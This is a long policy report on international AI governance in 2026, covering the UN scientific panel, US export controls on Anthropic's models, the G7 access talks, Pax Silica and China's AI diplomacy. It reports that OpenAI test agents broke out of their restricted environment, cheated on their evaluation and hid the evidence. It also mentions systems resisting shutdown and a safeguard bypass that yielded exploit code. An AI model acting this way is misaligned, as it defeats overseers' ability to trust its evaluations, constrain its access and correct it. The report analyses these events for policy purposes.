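The UN General Assembly's final text expressly limits the new panel and dialogue to non-military matters. The opening paragraph of a June draft had used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The panel can probably examine whether a commercial model would help a terrorist, but not an army's use of AI to choose targets.

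| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa |
| Role of governments | Nominees from 29 states comment on drafts | The Assembly appoints the 40 members |
| Subject | Since 2026, risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
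| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Support staff | British AI institute and Mila | UN staff, within existing resources |

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart to the scientific panel. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. Its wide agenda, set by the Assembly, includes safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of national rules. The two co-chairs summarise each meeting, so governments do not have to agree on a declaration. This avoids the disputes over wording seen in Paris, but it also means that governments have no joint text to sign.

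The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have asked for one but did not. That same morning, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### The American objection and the vote of February 2026

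The United States made its opposition clear within a month. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

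CSIS traces the objection to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says that international bodies tend to promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China has growing influence over them. Kratsios also described concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation", a view that leaves little reason for a world body to study the subject.

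The Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, at the request of the United States. It approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The count does not include the other 72 member states. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer.

The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

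Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted for the list but urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat help for poorer countries as a "core issue".

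The American complaint about regulation does not fit the panel, which is not allowed to recommend policies. It fits the Dialogue somewhat better, because the Assembly has asked the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to seek "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. A government that wants no global rules might prefer to stop that process early. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration the same month, so it seems to object more to a standing UN institution than to a one-off text.

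### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The United States attended after all, but sent working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

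Plenary sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Assembly had excluded military AI from the Dialogue's remit.

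During the preparations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, which provide the most useful evidence of what participants wanted. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The emphasis on development in Paris and New Delhi thus reflected more than the preferences of the French and Indian hosts. Governments may still have considered safety important without ranking it first.

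The main idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as a way to link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Smaller groups of countries would work on shared problems, and a UN partnerships hub would help them exchange results. Costa Rica suggested a modest target of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, under which countries would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories, similar documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages.

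If one country's incident reports include every unauthorised login by an AI agent and another's include only those that cause financial loss, nobody can tell from the totals where agents misbehave more often. A common definition of an incident would make the totals comparable without requiring both countries to regulate AI in the same way. However, Chatham House warns that the UN cannot bind the United States or China through this approach, and that it could cause more fragmentation if handled badly.

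People who discussed the meeting at a Brookings event later in July were mostly positive but found the talks abstract. Several saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. They agreed that any multilateral forum would make more progress with American engagement.

### What the UN panel has published

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to children's safety. The members found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Rudaw reports that the members saw no scientific guarantee that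 AI would remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

The panel also warned that clear evidence might come too late to act on, a problem the Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

Tanner and colleagues listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as subjects for the panel's next briefs. In July, however, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach and published an advance version on 21 September.

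In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes three conditions that together make loss of control possible: an AI system must have a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The UN scientific panel concluded that OpenAI's agents had collectively pursued a misaligned goal, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The agents tried to cheat on their evaluation and hide the evidence, and they left their restricted environment to do it. A misaligned goal differs from an ordinary error, such as deleting the wrong file after misreading its name, which an agent should make less often as it becomes more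 competent. Greater competence would make an agent that is trying to cheat better at cheating.

The panel draws the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. The members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they do not treat their uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

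The panel's brief appears to contradict the Safety Report, which found in February that current systems could not pose a risk of loss of control. They differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The panel uses the term when people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, while the Safety Report requires that there be no clear way to regain control. Because OpenAI did stop its agents, the breach does not meet the Safety Report's definition, though it comes much closer to meeting the panel's. Governments that want to use both documents would be better served by a single definition.

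The brief also drew criticism for being too lenient on the company. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and neglected established rules on corporate liability. They also question its choice of case and criticize its lack of transparency.

The panel did identify failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. These are human failures, and a court could hold a company liable for them whatever the agents were trying to do. But the critics are right that emphasis matters, because ministers may fund research if they think the main problem is how models learn, or turn to inspections and fines if they think the company was careless. The evidence in the brief supports both approaches.

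### The meetings of December 2026 and May 2027

The General Assembly plans to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the plenary's purpose as building political support for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The recent incidents have made autonomous agents an obvious subject, including how to identify them and who is responsible for what they do, but an informal meeting is unlikely to settle these questions.

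At the May meeting, the panel is due to present its next annual report, and the co-chairs must consult governments on common priorities. The co-chairs' conclusions will go into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues expect the review to coincide with the Dialogue, but the Assembly's resolution schedules it for the session that opens in September 2027.

At the review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly has fixed no date or place for a Dialogue after 2027. A new Secretary-General could not abolish it alone, as Chatham House points out, but could give it little attention.

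### The case for a universal body

The main argument for the UN is legitimacy. Only 29 of its 193 members have a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, and three of those, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are African. The other governments can read the report but have no official way to say that it misses a problem in their country. According to Newsday, Guterres said the UN panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

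Wider membership also brings different questions. A health ministry deciding whether to buy a diagnostic chatbot, for example, needs to know who will see patients' data and whether the advice is equally good for all patients. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report leaves out privacy and bias. The UN panel has a mandate to cover them alongside the extreme risks, and its members come from all five UN regions.

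Representation on the panel does not give a country computing power. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN promotes the rapid spread of AI through private investment and so risks making poorer countries more dependent on the large companies whose power the panel warns about. The panel partly addresses this concern by attributing the divide between countries to unequal influence over how AI develops, as well as unequal access, and by including local talent and public institutions in the remedy. But it has no power to pay for them, and its own support has to come from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

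### The case against it, and some replies

The UN is slow to set up institutions. Governments agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024 and received its preliminary report 21 months later, whereas Bengio's first group published its interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit. But the panel has been quick since it began work. It published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the disclosure, while the last full edition of the Safety Report was already out of date on AI agents. Most of the delay came from negotiations that states don't need to repeat unless they reopen the panel's mandate at the review.

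State influence is a more lasting concern. CSIS notes that many Western governments wanted an independent panel chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape it. Members serve as individuals and disclose conflicts of interest, and the resolution does not require governments to approve their reports, but Ukraine's complaint shows that disclosure may not satisfy a government that distrusts another country's candidate. Britain requested published working rules, which would let outsiders check how members settle disputes. The Safety Report is also subject to state influence, since one government commissioned it and provides much of its staff.

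The criticism that the two groups duplicate each other's work is partly right. Both summarise existing research, cover AI agents and loss of control, and avoid recommendations. Bengio's team reduced the overlap by narrowing the Safety Report, but the panel then chose a frontier risk for its first brief. Two assessments can be useful if separate teams check each other's reasoning. But Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, although dozens of other experts work on each.

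Merging the Safety Report and the UN panel would create other problems. A separate Safety Report can continue if the Assembly weakens the panel in 2027, and the panel can reach governments that have no part in the Safety Report. Keeping both seems reasonable for now, provided the two groups agree on terms and divide the work more clearly.

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel solves the problem of access to evidence. The General Assembly told the panel to assess existing research and gave it no right to demand data from companies or test their unreleased models. Guterres has invited experts from frontier developers and AI institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They can decline, and the United States, the government with the most leverage over the American companies, voted against appointing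 the panel's members.

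## Access to advanced models: the G7, US partner groups and China's offer

Like the UN panel, most governments depend on a few companies for access to the models they worry about. Until 2026 they argued mainly about testing before release, because customers in most countries could use a leading developer's model once it went on sale. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two new models. Governments then began to argue about who may use the strongest models as well as who may inspect them, and the United States and China took different positions.

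### The order on foreign nationals

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter to the press.

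The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under American export rules, giving a foreign national in the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

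Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship. Checking is harder when the model runs inside another company's product. If an American firm used a coding tool that sends requests to Fable 5, Anthropic would not know whether the programmer was American or Japanese. Greenberg Traurig warned firms that their duties could extend to such indirect use.

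### The evidence behind the order

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. It also says every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners help that they could also get from a Chinese developer.

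Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government also had some reason for caution, since Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities behind its safeguards. Three days after the release, officials could hardly know whether the researchers had found a small gap or a large one. That uncertainty would justify a short suspension for everybody, but it is a weaker argument for one based on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same prompts while a British security researcher was locked out.

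The company and the government also had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score each technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it requires from an attacker, and how easily other people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because older models could do the same. A shared scale would not have settled the dispute, but allied governments could have asked Washington for the technique's score.

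### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

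The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick's letter required the company to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

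Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. These commitments should improve American testing, but they give foreign governments nothing directly. Anthropic wrote that it hoped the arrangement could be the start of a template for global coordination.

Other countries could not easily tell whether the order reflected a new policy or a dispute with one company. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) places the order in a longer dispute, in which the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that designation. But other events suggested a wider policy. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily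 give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

### The reaction in Europe and Canada

The order ended the European Union's access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June, after weeks of negotiation. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch". According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier AI critical infrastructure, although many avoided criticising the United States directly.

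Many of these governments already wanted to depend less on American technology. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) describes a European Commission package of 3 June to promote European chips, cloud computing and open-source software, and a Canadian strategy published a day later. Canada and Germany had formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance earlier in the year, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere announced that it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. All of this came before 12 June, so the order strengthened the case for plans that already existed.

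The plans will take years to produce an alternative. In December 2026 eight large European firms, including the chip equipment maker ASML, Airbus and Siemens, presented a Tech Creators Coalition in Paris. Eighty companies also presented thirty projects worth just over €3 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). That is much less than the investment Macron announced at the Paris summit in 2025. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the December meeting that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

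### Evian: access for "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order was still in force. Macron, the host, planned to push for European access and had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In an Associated Press report carried by WGAU, he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but described their response as "strictly nationalist".

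G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), G7 countries would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) presents the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. France feared both attacks made with such models and being denied access to them when it needed to protect its energy, water, communications and health networks.

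The partners could be countries or companies, according to The National (2026). If France were a partner, its government might decide which hospitals and power companies could use a model to look for weaknesses in their systems. If the partners were companies, a French bank might have the model while the French government's testers did not. The scheme was also reportedly meant for defence rather than evaluation. A company defending its network uses a model to find flaws in its software, while an AI institute needs to find flaws in the model itself, which may mean running it with its safeguards switched off and publishing unwelcome results.

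Reports from the summit also describe a proposal for common rules, made by companies rather than the White House. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules and that Canada agreed. Altman told the meeting that countries needed an international forum to draw up guardrails and that safety should not be left to technology companies. An American-led coalition would give allies some influence over the rules, but Washington would still decide how much, and China would have no say.

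The leaders agreed on more modest steps in their written statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada's office. They turned to finance ministers and central bank governors because of the rapid progress of frontier models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts were to assess how these models affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. A G7 group of cyber experts was to share information and identify good practice "as appropriate".

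The G7 leaders' most useful promise for AI safety got less attention. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that they unanimously agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models and to develop common standards for assessing them. Five of the seven countries, and the EU, belong to the testing network, so they already have people who could do this. But the passage Bitter quotes doesn't specify which models would be evaluated, set a deadline or grant a right of access before release, so even impartial evaluations might be limited to what developers have chosen to publish.

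The leaders did not settle the trusted partners scheme. They also failed to address the use of US and Chinese models in their own jurisdictions, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 showed that US allies could not count on access to advanced models. The company launched the model on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have access either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for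 Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the report "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that no British strategy should rely on Britain's AI Security Institute for more than another two years. One model from one company is weak evidence for such a broad forecast, and no published order required Anthropic to refuse. But Britain had been the United States' closest testing partner. If it could lose access because of a company's decision, the network's other members had little reason to expect access themselves.

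### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, during the New Delhi summit. The alliance aims to secure its members' supply of the chips, minerals, energy and equipment that AI depends on and to reduce their reliance on China for them, not to carry out safety testing.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of five other countries. He later said at the Hudson Institute that the group, which Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had already joined, would work on membership, policy and projects. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026. The article appeared while the access order was still in force, so European governments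 were protesting against American control over models while joining an American-led group on the supplies needed to make them. These positions are compatible, because a country that fears being cut off by Washington may also fear being cut off by Beijing.

The Pax Silica Declaration covers subjects from mineral refining to "frontier foundation models". The members encourage joint projects, promise to coordinate on investment security, and oppose dumping and other practices that distort markets. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "evaluation", though the members do call trustworthy systems essential to their security and prosperity. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Six months later, the American order cut off citizens of Japan, South Korea and every other founding partner. The members had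 promised only to "endeavor", and the United States broke no legal duty, but the promise gave partners little protection in a security dispute.

The wording has also softened. In the December 2025 text quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the members objected to "state-backed" overcapacity and wanted to keep technology from "countries or entities of concern". A copy on a Lithuanian government website contains neither phrase. Countries that trade heavily with China probably found the softer version easier to sign.

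On 15 November 2026, members of the group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the number of governments at nine, but the State Department lists ten, the United States and nine partners.

| Text or group | Date | Governments | Purpose |
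|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | At the founding: United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Secure supplies for AI, from minerals to models |
| G7 "trusted partners" scheme | Discussed in June 2026 | Undecided | Access to advanced American models for cyber defence |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom | Protection of the technology and infrastructure behind AI |
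| World AI Cooperation Organization | Announced in July 2025 | 29 countries by July 2026, led by China | Common rules and technical standards; wider access to AI |

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists two categories that the signatories agreed they want to protect. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge, along with the components needed to make them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy and computer networks. A chipmaking machine might be designed in one country, assembled from parts made in several others and shipped through another's port, so a theft or blockage at any stage can affect all of those countries. The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling.

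They plan five working groups, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The groups will cover policies that favour innovation, the adoption of "super intelligence" (the US government's official term for AI since September), supply chain cooperation, supply chain security hubs, and security and resilience. The last group might touch on model safety, for instance by protecting model weights against theft, but preventing theft doesn't show whether a model is dangerous in its owner's hands.

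*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the declaration doesn't create a common list of controlled technologies or a binding export regime. The article, which draws on the Financial Times, also reports that some EU members feared the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026), but there was no public confirmation by early December.

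Six of the ten signatories belong to the testing network. Canada, France, Kenya and the EU are in the network but did not sign in November, while India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed but are not in the network. The difference is consistent with the two groups' purposes. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, and India offers a large market and skilled workers, but these strengths do not qualify a country to evaluate models. The network has no say over who gets chips.

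Pax Silica has also moved into regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration on regulatory policy. If those governments start to see light regulation as part of what makes a country a reliable supplier, a group founded to deal with supply could influence safety rules without testing models.

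China objected to the November declaration. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive groupings. The State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that the group was not meant to isolate any country.

### China's offer to developing countries

China had been preparing a broader offer for over a year. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced a global AI cooperation organisation with open membership, and the government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Days earlier, the Trump administration had released its AI Action Plan, which supported spreading American technology abroad. Both governments wanted other countries to build on their systems, but China also offered them membership in the new organisation.

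On the last day of the Evian summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a white paper on global governance in which the government criticised trade wars and emphasised support for the global South. Wang said China was "accelerating the establishment" of the organisation and invited all countries to join. Zhao Haibing, a senior economic official, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology, promised help with skills and technology, and supported a leading role for the UN.

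This position appeals to countries that had no seat at Evian. The G7 leaders were discussing whom to trust with American models, and most developing countries could not expect priority. Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and adapt. A university in Zambia can fine-tune such a model for a local language without asking the Chinese government, though it still needs the computing power to run it.

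At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called open source a "rare, historic opportunity" and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (quoted in Capelouto, 2026, *Token diplomacy*). He did not name the United States, but said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

Chinese officials and executives had taken the same message to the UN's AI for Good meeting in Geneva the week before. In a side room, they spoke to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries in the Group of Friends of Global Governance, an alliance China formed in 2025. They described how open models could help those countries' economies. Leaders of the American frontier laboratories were absent, although Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented.

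### Does the new organisation exist?

The World AI Cooperation Organization appears to have been formed in the summer of 2026. On 17 June Wang was still speaking of setting it up, but by late July Capelouto described it as a new group of 29 countries, through which Xi had pledged to help align rules and technical standards. The United States is not a member. Capelouto does not name the 29 countries, so his account does not show how many build advanced models or have an AI institute.

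China invited every UN member to join, and 29 countries, about 15% of the membership, have done so. That is a respectable start for a body announced less than a year earlier, but it is far from universal membership. The count shows only that governments joined. To function, the organisation needs staff, a budget and a way of making decisions, and to work on safety it would also need people who can test models and permission to test them. The China analyst Kyle Chan, cited by Capelouto, thinks Chinese AI diplomacy is symbolically significant but lacks substance.

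Many officials whom Capelouto met in Geneva were wary of using models whose developers had not disclosed their training data. One team of testers found that an assistant built on a DeepSeek model could bring Chinese positions on Taiwan into its answers, which would be a problem for an agency researching semiconductor policy. The US State Department says that Chinese offers of partnership lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. The US government has a commercial interest in making this claim because it wants the same countries to buy American systems.

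The Next Web describes the result as two systems, an American alliance with controlled access and a Chinese one built on free models, but governments have been more flexible. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, which was financed with Chinese loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of the country's ICT commission, is developing a national model that start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet it is among the governments that seem relaxed about using Chinese AI.

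### What restricted access does for safety

The two offers are mainly about trade, influence and security, but they also affect safety, because how a developer releases a model determines who can misuse it, who can examine it and who can correct a mistake.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can change it after release. For example, Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier, which it could apply to every user of Fable 5 at once. It could also watch for patterns of misuse, and it had already shown that it could switch the model off. These powers would be valuable if a model turned out to help people make biological weapons.

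Restricting access to a model offers protection only while few other models have the same dangerous ability. If Kimi K2.7 could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, an attacker locked out of Fable 5 could download Kimi K2.7 instead. Restrictions on one country's models can give defenders more time, but the benefit shrinks as other developers catch up.

Restrictions can also keep out people who would make the model safer. The June order excluded foreign researchers at Anthropic, and in September the company's own decision kept the British institute from testing Mythos 5.1 before release. Foreign governments then have to rely on what the developer and American officials tell them. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that its researchers agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That may well be true, but a ministry in Berlin or Nairobi couldn't check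 it. The testing network's joint exercises had already shown why a second testing team is useful.

A government that supplies access can use it as leverage. It can demand better safeguards, which would be good for safety, or concessions on trade and regulation, which might not be. The ally can't easily predict which demand it will face, and Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls prolongs that uncertainty.

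### What open weights do for safety

An institute can download an open-weight model without asking anyone for access, run the same test a hundred times and let another institute repeat it, as the testing network has done. No company can veto the results, and no foreign government can end the work halfway through. This is a considerable advantage for countries that would never be on a list of trusted partners.

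But the developer can't recall an open model after releasing it. If researchers discover a month later that a few prompts make the model write working attack code, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep it. The developer also can't force users to run a classifier alongside the model. Samm Sacks, a China analyst cited by Capelouto, answers the charge of censorship in Chinese models by pointing out that users can change the content restrictions because the weights are open. She is right, but users can try to remove restrictions on weapons in the same way.

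Testers can use a model's weights to study how it behaves, but not to learn what data the developer trained it on or what the developer's own tests found. Every evaluator may miss harmful behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Because publishing the weights is irreversible, the most important evaluation takes place before release, when outsiders have no more access to an open model than to a closed one.

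The case for open weights is strong for models with modest abilities, because a health ministry gains a tool that nobody can take away and a criminal gains little that he could not find elsewhere. For a model that could give a small group the means to cause mass harm, being able to withdraw it matters more, provided that people outside the developer's home country can examine it first.

Such an arrangement is technically possible. An institute could work on the developer's servers, or in a secure facility in its own country, and publish a summary that leaves out attack instructions. Britain and the United States did a version of this in their 2024 pre-release tests. The G7 could include evaluators among its trusted partners, and China could ask its developers to admit foreign testers before they publish their weights. The offers the two sides made in the summer of 2026 included neither step.

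## The United States and China: bilateral talks without shared rules

The United States is not a member of China's new organisation, and China is not one of Washington's trusted partners. The two governments have instead dealt with each other directly, once in Geneva in 2024 and then at three summits in 2026. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, but had not published rules for either.

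### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls the attempt "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blames poor preparation, which left the two delegations with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. His criticism suggests that the failure had causes besides rivalry.

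Biden and Xi made more progress on the narrower subject of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment probably required little concession from either leader, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It also left a large gap, because it did not address AI systems that inform the decision. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning still makes the decision, but the system has shaped most of what he knows.

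### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days later, presents the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post.

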